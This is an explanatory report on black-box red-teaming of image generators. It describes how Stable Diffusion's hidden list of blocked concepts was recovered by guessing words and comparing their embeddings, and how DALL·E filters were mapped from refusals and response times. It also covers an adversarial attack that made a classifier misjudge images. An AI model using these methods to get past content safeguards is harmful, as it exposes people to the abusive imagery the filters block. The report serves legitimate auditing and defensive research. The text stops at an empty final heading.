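# Black-box red-teaming of text-to-image systems for harmful outputs

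## How an image system is protected and what an outside tester can see

A text-to-image system makes pictures from written descriptions. Its core is an image model, a neural network trained on a very large number of captioned pictures. The developer surrounds this model with filters that can stop a request or a finished picture, often a language model that rewrites the request first, and an app or programming interface through which people use the system. These systems are now ordinary consumer products. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's tools alone produce 4 billion images a week.

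Developers forbid some kinds of picture and use safeguards to enforce the ban. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that someone can fix the fault. In black-box red-teaming, the tester works from outside. They can send requests and look at what comes back, but cannot see the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the code, or the filters' scores. The tester therefore has to infer what the safeguards are and where they fail. How much the tester can infer depends a good deal on how the system's parts fit together.

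### One request, from prompt to picture

OpenAI's guide for developers uses the example of a request for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The request is clearly within the rules, so it is a good one to trace through the system.

A request first goes through the input filter, which checks it before the system starts generating an image. The filter can be as crude as a list of banned words, or it can be a language model that checks the whole request against a written policy, as in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026). If the user has uploaded a picture to edit, the filter has to check that too.

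Next, the system rewrites the prompt. The original sentence leaves unclear which animal wears the scarf. The rewritten version puts it on the otter, describes both animals as "cute and friendly", and adds a warm style that the user didn't request. OpenAI rewrites prompts to get better pictures, and developers who use the conversational version of its interface can read the new text in a field of the response. Rewriting also matters for safety, because the image model works from the rewritten text. A rewrite can drop a harmful detail, and in principle it can add one. The two texts can also differ greatly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), for example, describes a thinking mode that uses web search and reasoning to get from a basic prompt to a final image.

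An image model cannot use words directly, so a text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Training arranges these coordinates so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

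The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Dividing by the two lengths makes the score depend only on direction. In an invented example with two-number embeddings, "otter" is (4, 3), "beaver" is (3, 4) and "invoice" is (−3, 4), each of length 5. Otter and beaver score (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, so they point in almost the same direction. Otter and invoice score (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0, so they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but the calculation is the same. Some encoders, the best known being CLIP, place pictures and text in one shared space, so the same calculation can compare a photograph with a phrase, and several filters rely on this.

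A diffusion model then generates the image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by the embedding. An autoregressive model instead builds the image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before, roughly as a chatbot builds a sentence. OpenAI (2025) called this a fundamental difference between the generator inside its GPT-4o chat model and the earlier DALL·E. An autoregressive system may have no separate text encoder. Other systems keep the two parts separate. For example, the sample code for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, an open-weight model (the public can download its weights), can run the text encoder on one machine and the image model on another.

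The output filter comes last and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) describes a general layout with up to four filters, three on the text side and one on the finished image, and notes that a filter may change a request instead of rejecting it. For the cat and the otter, no filter needs to act, and the user gets a picture.

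### Three kinds of filter, and the model's own refusals

Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) knew of no existing classification of these filters, so in *SneakyPrompt* they grouped them by what each one examines. A text filter checks the words or their embedding, and may block any text whose embedding is close to that of a banned word. An image filter is usually a classifier trained on pictures labelled "sensitive" or "not sensitive". A text-image filter uses both text and image. They put the open-source Stable Diffusion in this last group because its filter compares the finished image with stored text embeddings of 17 unsafe concepts. The fit is slightly odd, since the comparison doesn't include the user's prompt. OpenAI's check on an uploaded photograph together with the editing instruction is a clearer example. A photograph of a stranger and a request to put someone in a prison cell may each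 be acceptable alone, but the combination might break a rule.

Each kind of filter misses some harmful content. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of risky requests, compared a keyword list, a text classifier, two image classifiers and a combination of all four. The two text-side filters caught more than the two image-side ones. One image classifier did well on pornography and less well on everything else, while the text classifier handled sexual and political requests but had little success with copyright. The keyword list did very well, but the benchmark's makers had built it themselves, so its score is probably inflated. The differences between categories seem more useful than the overall scores, because a filter with a good overall score may cover one category and little else, and only results broken down by category will show that.

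Many filters produce a score and block content when the score passes a chosen threshold. This threshold sets the decision boundary between what the safeguard allows and what it blocks. Google's image model Imagen blocks responses whose confidence scores for certain safety attributes pass a set level, and customers can ask for permission to change that level, according to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*. OpenAI offers developers a standard setting and a less restrictive one. So two customers of the same product can face different boundaries.

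All of these checks sit outside the image model. Developers also train the model itself to avoid some content, though a user may not notice the difference between this and a filter. Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini's image generation distinguishes between the model declining in ordinary text and a safety filter blocking the prompt or the picture. In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, a developer, TKR_Josh, had turned off every adjustable filter but still got replies like "Sorry, I am unable to help you with that", and asked whether this was a bug. A trained refusal would explain these replies, since filter settings don't affect it.

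Black Forest Labs trains its FLUX.2 models to suppress certain concepts. Because a model that only generates images cannot refuse in words, an outside tester sees just a harmless picture when this works. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) lists what human labellers looked for when a model avoided a violation: it might ignore the prompt, crop the image or obscure part of it. This training matters more than usual for open-weight models, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filters out. The licence for FLUX.2 [dev] requires filters or manual review, but it does not technically prevent someone from running the model without a filter.

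### What comes back to the tester

An image gives the most direct evidence. If it violates the policy, the request can produce a violation in this product, however the system works internally. A harmless image is much harder to interpret. Prompt rewriting may have removed the harmful part, training may have suppressed it, or the model may have drawn something else by chance and might produce a violation on the next attempt.

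A refusal suggests that the system recognised the request as forbidden, but it doesn't always show which part of the system recognised it. Language models are also somewhat random, so one placed in front of the image model can treat identical prompts differently, as Villa and colleagues point out. Careful testers therefore repeat a request, because a single refusal is weak evidence that the system will refuse it consistently.

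Error messages can show whether a system blocked the prompt or the picture. When OpenAI's interface stops a request for policy reasons, the error may include the stage (input, output or, rarely, unknown) and broad categories such as harassment or violence, but it leaves out the internal labels and scores. Google Cloud publishes a table of numerical codes, most of them tied to one category and to either the prompt or the picture. In an undated forum post, *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer asks for a close-up of a determined man in a sharp suit named John Smith and receives code 29310472. Google's table lists that code as a celebrity check on the prompt, so the picture did not trigger it. The name presumably did. Some Imagen versions can also return rounded safety scores for both input and output, according to Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*. With a score,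 a tester can see how close a request came to the boundary, which isn't possible with a plain yes or no.

When Gemini declines a request in words, it returns the finish code STOP, which also marks an ordinary completed reply. A script that counts only safety codes will therefore miss these refusals.

When the interface returns the rewritten prompt, it helps a tester work out why an image is harmless. If the rewrite removed the risky element, the image model never received it, so the harmless image is little evidence of how the model would handle it. If the element is still in the rewritten prompt, a later stage made the image harmless.

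A tester can also measure response time. A refusal that arrives sooner than an image could be generated suggests that the system blocked the prompt before generation began, and Villa and colleagues used such timing differences to map DALL·E's filters. A single measurement is weak evidence because generation times vary widely. OpenAI's documents give six seconds for the fastest images and up to two minutes for complex prompts.

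All of these signals come from one interface with one set of settings, so a finding about "the model" may apply only to that way of reaching it. In another forum post, *API Issue*, a developer complains that OpenAI's programming interface refused, at the less restrictive setting, what ChatGPT always accepted. The developer had asked for six images and got one generic error. This is a single complaint, and the results may have differed because ChatGPT rewrote the request first.

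### Black-box, partial and full access

Work on AI auditing usually divides access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, mostly with language models in mind. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and observe its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as embeddings or the probabilities behind an output. White-box access covers everything, including the network's intermediate calculations and the ability to train the model further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, logs, documents and versions of a model that don't refuse requests.

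"Grey-box" is used in more than one sense. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to logs, system prompts and configuration but not to the weights or training data, which is roughly what a company has when it deploys someone else's model. For an image system, this second kind of partial access is probably the more valuable. If a log records which filter fired and at what score, a tester can read there what a black-box tester might send thousands of requests to find out.

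*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. The paper also describes the results as guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, which is too strong for a product that has random outputs and that its developer can update at any time. Still, a violating image from the public product is direct evidence of what that product produced, which reading the code cannot fully provide.

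Black-box testing cannot show that violations are absent. Suppose 300 independent requests of one kind produce no violations. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of that result would be 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5 percent. The tester can therefore rule out rates above 1 percent fairly confidently for that kind of request, but can say nothing about kinds nobody tried. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case against relying on black-box access alone. Charnock and colleagues add that limited access leads to false negatives, meaning dangerous capabilities that go undetected, and that safeguards on a released product can hide what the underlying model can do.

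An image product may produce no gore because its model draws gore badly, or because a single filter catches all of it. In the second case, the product could start producing gore if that filter failed. A tester usually needs deeper access to tell the two cases apart. Black Forest Labs, for example, gave the testing firm Cinder early, intermediate and final versions of its FLUX.2 models, and reports that safety training cut vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions. The figure is the company's own account of its product, but a tester with only the released models could not have measured the change.

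Developers have reasons to limit outside access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with access to the safety classifiers would learn their weak points, and that attackers could use that knowledge if it leaked. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside access remains at the developer's discretion and is often black-box only.

### Deliberate tests, ordinary users and the usual harms

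A red-teamer will try many requests to get a violation, and Villa and colleagues assume an attacker with no limit on the number. An ordinary user who wants a birthday card may get a disturbing picture by accident. These are different risks, and you can tell very little about one from the rate of the other. OpenAI notes that it designed the prompts in its own safety tests to provoke violations, so the results do not reflect how often such prompts occur in real use. Even if only one image in a million went wrong by accident (an invented rate), 4 billion images a week would include 4,000 bad ones.

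Ordinary users also run into the safeguards. In a Google forum thread, *Nano Banana Pro*, customers complain that the system blocked swimwear advertising and a picture of a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. These complaints can't show how common such blocks are, since people rarely post about the pictures that worked.

Most policies on harmful images cover sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm. They usually also cover deception about real people, such as a fake photograph of a politician or an intimate image made without the person's consent. The other categories vary by company. Yang and colleagues counted 11 filtered categories for DALL·E 2, while Midjourney blocked whatever went beyond a PG-13 film rating. Google's table has separate entries for celebrities, children, personal information and vulgar language. OpenAI lists fabricated depictions of real people under "other", next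 to religious satire, and has a separate heading for political images. Comparing companies category by category is therefore risky, even where the headings look alike.

Some of the disagreement is about values, since views of what makes a picture harmful differ between cultures, regions and countries, as Villa and colleagues observe. The law settles part of it, because sexual images of children are illegal very widely. Black Forest Labs concentrates its testing on these and on intimate images made without consent. Much of the rest depends on the customer. Black Forest Labs lets developers adjust its gore filter to suit their uses, so a horror studio and a primary school can choose different settings. Google lets customers block people and faces altogether, so a portrait of an adult can be a violation under one customer's settings and acceptable under another's. A tester who calls an image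 a violation therefore has to specify the policy and settings that apply.

### The basic measures, in one invented example

Suppose a tester sends 100 requests to an image system. A person has already checked them against the policy and found that 40 ask for something forbidden and 60 are harmless. The system's input filter blocks 36 of the 100.

| | Refused | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
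| Forbidden requests | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless requests | 6 | 54 | 60 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are true violations, here 30 of 36, or 83 percent. Recall is the share of true violations that the filter flags, here 30 of 40, or 75 percent. The six harmless requests that the filter refused are false blocks, 10 percent of all harmless requests.

Ten forbidden requests got through, and each produced a picture. A judge, who may be a person or a model, then decides which pictures break the policy. Suppose the judge finds four violations, and the other six pictures are harmless because the rewriting or the image model left out the harmful part. The attack success rate is the share of test attempts that yield a violating image, which here is 4 of 40, or 10 percent. Dividing by the ten pictures instead would give 40 percent, and dividing by all 100 requests would give 4 percent.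 A stricter judge might find six violations, which would raise the rate from 10 percent to 15. All these figures describe the same system, so an attack success rate means little unless the judge and the denominator are also reported.

Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common violations are among the requests. In the test, 40 percent of requests were forbidden. If only 40 of 10,000 requests in ordinary traffic were forbidden and the filter performed exactly as before, it would still catch 30 of the 40, but it would also refuse 996 of the 9,960 harmless requests. Precision would fall from 83 percent to about 3 percent, meaning that nearly all the refused requests would be harmless.

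A black-box tester can work out these figures for the input filter, provided the error messages show which stage blocked the request. This is harder for the output filter, because its recall is the share of violating pictures it catches, and the tester never sees those. Only someone who can see the blocked images, normally the developer, can count them.

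## The undocumented safety filter of Stable Diffusion

In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download. Diffusers, a popular software library for running it, included a filter that replaced explicit pictures with a black image. The filter's code was public, but its developers had not documented the 17 concepts it blocked and had stored them only as embeddings, which are lists of numbers. That autumn, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out which words the embeddings stood for in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. Stability AI has since moved on to other safeguards, so the result is mostly of historical interest, but few outsiders have come as close to identifying the exact rule behind a safeguard.

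### One threshold for each concept

CLIP, the shared encoder for pictures and texts, turned each finished picture into an embedding of 768 numbers. The filter then calculated the cosine similarity between this embedding and each of the 17 stored ones. Every concept had its own threshold, and a single match was enough:

block the image if cos(image, concept *i*) > threshold *i* for at least one *i*

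The thresholds ranged from about 0.18 to 0.22 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. CLIP rarely gives an image and a text a score near 1, even when the text describes the image well.

The filter also held three "special care" concepts. A picture that matched one of these was not blocked for that reason alone. Instead, the code made the 17 main checks stricter by adding 0.01 to each score, which has the same effect as lowering each threshold by 0.01. The code appears in Boykis (2022), in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*. (Rando and colleagues describe this step correctly in their text, but their pseudocode has it the wrong way round.)

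Suppose someone builds such a filter to keep bicycles out of pictures, with "helmet" as a special care concept. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Concept | Threshold | Café terrace | Same terrace, helmet on a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| bicycle | 0.20 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| tricycle | 0.22 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| helmet (special care) | 0.21 | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| Result | | shown | blocked |

In the first picture, no score passes its threshold. In the second, the helmet lowers the other two thresholds to 0.19 and 0.21, so the bicycle score, still 0.195, now passes its threshold and the filter blocks the picture. That score might come from iron chairs with round backs rather than a bicycle, in which case the second result is a false block.

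### Why the hidden list was easy to recover

An embedding can't be converted directly back into words, but anyone who has the encoder can guess a word, embed it and compare the result with the stored list. The encoder always turns the same text into the same numbers, so a similarity of 1 means the guess is right. Rando and colleagues compare this to recovering a weak password from its hash, the scrambled form a computer stores in place of the password.

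Guessing works because a filter for explicit pictures probably lists short English words and phrases for explicit content, and there aren't many of those. The researchers combined the 10,000 most common English words with lists of swear words, body parts and popular Reddit forums. Checking them all took about a minute on a graphics card that costs less than a dollar to rent. At 10,000 guesses a minute, trying all 100 million pairs of common words would take about a week, while guessing a random password of twelve lower-case letters would take millions of years.

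CLIP also made the job easier than a real hash would have. A good hash changes completely when one letter changes, so a nearly correct guess looks no closer than a random one. CLIP gives related texts similar embeddings, so a partly correct guess gets a high score. When no single word matched exactly, the researchers looked at the ten closest words and tried to assemble the phrase by hand.

They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, and their best guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. They also recovered two of the three special care concepts and came close on the third. After they published, someone told them that the list was available in plain text, with nothing linking to it, in a repository belonging to LAION, the organisation behind the model's training data. The list confirmed the exact matches and supplied the missing ones. The guess with a similarity of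 0.93 had the right topic but missed the most important word, because it described a naked person where the real entry described a child.

### What the filter caught and missed

All 17 concepts concerned sexual content or nudity, and the three special care concepts all described children, so the filter did not check for violence. In the researchers' tests, it let through violent and gory pictures, including violence against children, because the special care step only tightened the checks for sexual content. It also put no limits on realistic pictures of public figures, which OpenAI prohibited for DALL·E at the time.

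Sexual content also got past the filter, about half the time in one test. Rando and colleagues attribute this to the filter's use of one embedding for the whole image, because harmless content elsewhere in the scene can weaken the match. They suggest checking parts of the image separately, retraining the encoder to give explicit content more weight, or adding an input filter.

The filter also blocked harmless images. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 harmless results. When they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump near the concept "nsfw" (not safe for work). The filter also blocked Boykis's picture of dolphins. In *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, Stöckl (2022) generated 262,040 pictures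 from dictionary definitions of nouns, and the filter blacked out 1.76 percent of them, including some for "system clock". Some of the nouns were sexual, so the share of false blocks must be lower.

Later tests give a better idea of how well the filter did its actual job. *UnsafeBench* (2024) compared eight image classifiers on pictures that people had labelled, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

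F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The benchmark scored the Stable Diffusion filter on only one of its 11 categories, sexual content. The filter got 0.785, about what a filter with 83 percent precision and 75 percent recall would score. That was the best result among the small classifiers, and only the much larger GPT-4V did better. The filter was therefore a respectable nudity detector by the standards of the time, but people could easily mistake it for a general safety filter.

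The filter scored 0.833 on real-world pictures but 0.727 on AI-generated ones, the only kind an output filter has to judge. *UnsafeBench* found that classifiers often missed nudity in an artistic style and also made errors on pictures arranged in a grid. Part of the gap may come from how the benchmark collected its pictures. The AI-generated ones came from a public gallery, and if some of their makers had the filter on, it would already have removed the cases that were easiest to detect.

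*Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a public contest to find unsafe pictures, ran the filter on material that also included violence and stereotypes. The filter flagged 40 percent of the pictures that people judged unsafe and about 4 percent of the safe ones, and its precision was 96 percent. Precision was this high partly because about 70 percent of the contest's pictures were unsafe. If only 1 in 100 were, the same error rates would give a precision of about 8 percent. The contest's result can therefore be consistent with *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), which rejected the filter because of its high false positive rate.

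The narrow list still matters when researchers use the filter to judge whether an attack has produced an unsafe picture. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) used it for this alongside a nudity detector and Q16, a classifier that also covers violence and hate. Without Q16, a gory picture would probably have counted as safe, and the measured attack success rate for violence would have been close to zero however much violence the model produced.

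### What would carry over to a remote service

This test was only partly black-box. The filter ran on users' own machines, so Rando and colleagues could read its code, its thresholds and all 20 embeddings. They had close to white-box access to the filter and lacked only documentation and the words the embeddings represented. For the black-box part, they sent requests and checked which pictures came back black.

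That part would work on a remote service, where a tester can send material from several categories and compare how often the service blocks it. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested commercial image editors this way, using safe and unsafe pictures as inputs. In the sexual category, Google's Gemini accepted 65.2 percent of the safe pictures and 24.4 percent of the unsafe ones. In the hate category, OpenAI's GPT editor accepted 65.9 percent of the safe pictures and 68.1 percent of the unsafe ones, with no sign that it distinguished between them. These tests, which required no access to the editors' internals, show that the gap Rando and colleagues found in 2022 persists.

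A tester could also repeat the swimsuit comparison, changing only one name in the request. On a remote service, though, the name might trigger an input filter before the system makes any picture. The tester would still have found a false block, but might not know which filter caused it.

The dictionary method would not work on a remote service, because it needs the stored embeddings and the service keeps those on its own servers. A tester might conclude that the service rarely blocks violence, but could not tell whether violence was missing from the list or had a threshold set too high. Those faults need different repairs. Testers have to infer such details from the service's responses, as Villa and colleagues later did with DALL·E.

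### Should a developer publish the list?

Rando and colleagues argue that developers should document their safeguards. They appeal to an old principle of computer security, that a system's safety shouldn't depend on keeping its parts secret. Their practical argument seems stronger. People who build apps on Stable Diffusion won't know to add a filter for violence unless they know that the existing one ignores it. Secrecy can also hide censorship, since nobody can check what else the filter blocks. The researchers want developers to publish known failures, as the security industry does with software flaws, and to name a contact for reporting new ones.

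The developers gave two reasons for secrecy. In the model's public documentation, natolambert wrote that the concepts were "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter" (*Add safety module functionality to readme*). When Rando and colleagues reported their findings, the developers said they had wanted to spare users the explicit words. The researchers consider this concern valid but think the harms of secrecy outweigh it. A content warning above the list would probably have been enough.

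The worry about reverse-engineering is weak here, because users could remove the filter without decoding it. It is more serious for a remote service, where an attacker has to get past the filter. There is some evidence that knowing the filter's internals helps an attacker. *UnsafeBench* took images that the Stable Diffusion filter had classified correctly and used the filter's internal calculations to alter them imperceptibly. With the most effective method, the filter misclassified almost all of them, while random changes of the same size had no effect. However, this attack requires the classifier itself, and a list of the categories it covers would not be enough.

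The two sides are partly arguing about different information. An attacker can discover with a few requests that a filter ignores violence, so hiding that fact mostly hurts developers who build on the system. Exact thresholds and weights are more useful to an attacker, and most developers don't need them if they have error rates for each category. One reader of natolambert's text asked for something like this compromise, "at least broad hints" about what the filter detected besides nudity. It detected nothing else, and the question shows how easily the secrecy misled people.

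### What followed the filter

Rando and colleagues had argued that removing sensitive pictures from the training data would probably work much better than any output filter. Stability AI did this for the next version, in November 2022, using a LAION classifier to remove adult content before training, according to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. It's unclear whether the paper influenced the decision. Fortune (2022) attributed the new model's difficulty generating such content to the cleaner data. Users could not switch this change off as they could the filter.

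Training filters also make mistakes. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that the classifier had removed so many pictures of people that users had to work harder to generate people. These mistaken removals made the model worse at drawing people for every user, whereas a false block by the old filter affected only one picture. The company loosened the classifier within weeks.

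The standard setup for version 2.1 did not include the old output filter. In the forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, samulik asked how to get it back, and another user posted a few lines of code that would add it. In 2025, most of the fields in the filter's documentation, CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, still read "More information needed". A later tool, Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, is more open in that it can return the safety concept it applied as readable text.

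Stability AI runs the filters for its hosted services on its own servers. Lopez explains in *Understanding Content Filtering and Safeguards at Stability AI* that the company checks both prompts and pictures, and blurs or blocks what it flags. According to the company's transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, Stability AI built its text filters and image classifiers in-house and tests models before release. Outsiders cannot download these filters, so they have no embeddings to check guesses against.

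## Mapping the filters of DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from outside

OpenAI also kept the filters of DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 on its own servers. Villa and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, inferred which checks each system ran, and in what order, from the responses to their requests and the response times. Some of their conclusions follow almost by logic, but others are closer to educated guesses.

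OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists both models as shut down. Developers received notice on 14 November 2025 and lost access on 12 May 2026. A version of DALL·E remained in ChatGPT a little longer, with a retirement date of 30 August 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*. OpenAI now directs developers to its gpt-image-2.6 models. Nobody can rerun the experiments on the public service, but other researchers can still check the analysis because Villa and colleagues published their recorded decisions and response times, with a hash in place of each harmful prompt.

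Translating and rewording 42 requests from earlier studies produced 3,402 test prompts. The results also showed that the safeguards covered some languages less well than others.

### Sending the same prompts to both systems

If two systems share a filter, they should refuse the same prompts. The researchers sent 84 of their prompts to both.

| | DALL·E 2 accepted | DALL·E 2 refused |
|---|---|---|
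| DALL·E 3 accepted | 47 | 8 |
| DALL·E 3 refused | 11 | 18 |

For 19 prompts, one system refused and the other did not. Their overall refusal rates were close, at 31 percent for DALL·E 2 and 35 percent for DALL·E 3, so a tester who saw only these rates might have guessed that they used the same filter.

The eight prompts that only DALL·E 3 accepted are the most informative. If DALL·E 3 had applied DALL·E 2's text filter to the user's words, and that filter always gave the same answer to the same words, DALL·E 3 would have refused all eight. A single exception is enough to rule out that combination, so the tester doesn't need a large sample or an estimate of any rate.

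DALL·E 3 rewrote every prompt, so it could still have contained DALL·E 2's filter and applied it to the rewritten text, after the offending words had gone. To test this, the researchers collected rewritten prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted and sent the 100 with the highest harm scores to DALL·E 2, which refused 23. DALL·E 3 had made pictures from the same text, so even one refusal was enough to show that it wasn't applying the old filter to rewritten prompts. The 23 percent doesn't estimate how often the two systems differ, because the researchers deliberately chose the worst cases.

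The 11 prompts that only DALL·E 2 accepted are weaker evidence, because DALL·E 3 sometimes accepted a prompt on one attempt and refused it on another.

Villa and colleagues conclude that the two systems' filtering mechanisms were distinct, and that DALL·E 3 did not simply add new safeguards to DALL·E 2's. That is probably right, but the systems could have behaved differently even with identical filters. A refusal can come from any check in a chain, and the last check may examine the generated image. DALL·E 2 could have drawn something unacceptable from a rewritten prompt and blocked it, while DALL·E 3 drew something milder from the same words. A refusal that came back too soon for any image to exist would rule out this explanation, but the researchers do not report response times for the 23.

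### Was the public moderation tool one of the filters?

OpenAI also offers developers a free classifier, the Moderation API, which scores text for several kinds of harm and flags it if a score is high enough. It was a natural candidate for one of the image systems' filters. Anyone can query it separately, so a tester can compare its result for each prompt with what the image system did. This membership test checks whether a known filter is among the unknown ones.

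If the Moderation API had been checking prompts and blocking everything it flagged, neither DALL·E 2 nor DALL·E 3 would have accepted a flagged prompt.

| | Flagged prompts | Accepted anyway | Unflagged prompts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 15 | 1 (7%) | 69 | 57 (83%) |
| DALL·E 3 | 363 | 19 (5%) | 3,039 | 1,731 (57%) |

Both systems accepted some prompts that the Moderation API flagged. DALL·E 3 might have applied the check after rewriting prompts, so the researchers also ran the rewritten text of all 1,750 accepted prompts through the API. It flagged 11, and DALL·E 3 had made pictures from all of them. The researchers conclude that the Moderation API did not influence refusals in either system.

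The table also shows that correlation alone would have been misleading. Both systems refused more than nine in ten flagged prompts, so without the exceptions a tester could easily have concluded that the Moderation API was the filter. Any two competent filters will agree on a lot of material because the material is bad. The DALL·E 2 result rests on one prompt, and the tester could easily have found no counterexample. If an unrelated filter refuses 95 percent of flagged prompts, the chance that it refuses 15 in a row is 0.95 to the power 15, or about 46 percent, so 15 straight refusals would not have proved that the system used the API.

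"Did not influence refusals" is also a little too strong. The exceptions show that the system did not block everything the public tool flags at its public threshold, but it could have used the same classifier with a more lenient threshold. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) names the Moderation API as an example of the classifiers OpenAI applied to messages between ChatGPT and its users. Both accounts may be true, because the researchers ran their large batch of prompts through the DALL·E 3 API, and the card notes that the safeguards there sometimes differed from those in ChatGPT. The test result may therefore be right for the API but wrong for ChatGPT.

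### What response times can reveal

Comparing decisions shows whether filters differ, but not where in the system they are. Villa and colleagues used response times, a side channel, to locate the filters. They believed they were the first to map an image system's filters this way.

The idea is that some steps are much slower than others. This example uses invented times and a system that makes three checks.

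| Step | Duration | Finished after |
|---|---|---|
| Check against a word list | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Rewriting of the prompt | 3.0 s | 3.1 s |
| Check on the rewritten text | 0.2 s | 3.3 s |
| Generation of the picture | 9.0 s | 12.3 s |
| Check on the picture | 0.3 s | 12.6 s |

Refusals from this system arrive after 0.1, 3.3 or 12.6 seconds, and a tester who sees these three clusters can infer that it runs checks at three or more points. If a second text check ran right after the one at 3.3 seconds, its refusals would arrive at about 3.5 seconds. The time spent rewriting the prompt could easily vary by a second either way, so the tester could not tell the two checks apart. Testers can use response times to distinguish checks only if a slow step separates them or the checks themselves run at very different speeds, and they cannot detect a check that never blocks anything.

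### Fast and slower refusals from DALL·E 2

DALL·E 2 did not use a language model to rewrite prompts, so its timing was easier to read. The researchers chose 25 terms that it always refused, including the names of political leaders and words from the earlier study of the Stable Diffusion filter. They paired each term with an altered form and sent the two alternately, five times per pair, so that a busy moment on OpenAI's servers would affect both about equally. Then they took the median time for each. (The paper gives a total of 100 requests, which does not fit 25 pairs. The authors' own smaller version of the test, with five pairs, needs 50 requests, so the full one should have needed 250.)

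DALL·E 2 refused all the original terms within 0.25 seconds. It also refused the altered forms, but always took longer than that, and its refusal times varied much more. The difference between the two groups was more than eight times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The simplest explanation is that DALL·E 2 first checked the prompt against a list of forbidden terms, which is very fast. An altered form wasn't on the list, so it went on to a slower check, which stopped it. This is fairly good news for a defender, since the second check caught all 25 altered forms that the first one missed. The explanation also fits OpenAI's own statements. In *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* (2022), the company reported that it was rejecting attempts to create the likeness of public figures, including prominent politicians, and a list of names is an obvious way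 to start doing that.

The times do not show how the second check worked. Villa and colleagues suggest only that it may have compared the prompt's embedding with those of forbidden concepts, because computing an embedding takes longer than looking up a word and would be more sensitive to server load. A small text classifier would also have been slower and more variable than a word lookup.

### Early and late refusals from DALL·E 3

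DALL·E 3's fastest refusal took 1.07 seconds, against 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2. The gap is more striking because DALL·E 3's minimum comes from 4,001 observations and DALL·E 2's from only 274, and a larger sample has more chances to include an unusually quick response.

So something slow seems to have happened before DALL·E 3 could refuse anything. The researchers suggest that either rewriting came before all the filters, or DALL·E 3 had an early filter that was much slower than DALL·E 2's. They lean towards the first explanation because it would also account for identical prompts getting different decisions. The rewritten text may be harsher one time and gentler the next, and a later filter would respond to the difference. OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E-3?* supports part of this explanation by stating that GPT-4 rewrote every prompt sent through the programming interface and that developers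 could not turn this off. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, which covers the version of DALL·E 3 that Microsoft sold to its own customers, confirms that rewriting the same prompt could give different results. Neither document rules out a slow filter at the start.

Most refusals arrived within five seconds, but a small group arrived at around 12.5 seconds, just after the time at which successful pictures most often arrived. Villa and colleagues take this later group as a sign of an output filter. There would be no reason to spend ten seconds generating a picture before refusing a prompt for its wording, since generation takes most of the computation. An output filter needs a picture to check, so its refusals should arrive at about the same time as acceptable pictures, which is roughly what the researchers saw.

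Late refusals could have other causes. A busy server could delay an early refusal, though that should spread refusals over a range of times rather than cluster them near the moment when pictures are ready. A text check could also run alongside generation and report only at the end. According to OpenAI's card, when a classifier found a picture too sexual, the system sent the prompt back to DALL·E 3 with an instruction to steer away from such content, which would slow some requests whether or not they ended in a picture. The late group was also small, and the researchers describe it as a slight increase without testing whether it could be noise. On this evidence alone, the output filter is plausible but not well established.

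### The 4.8-second split and three error messages

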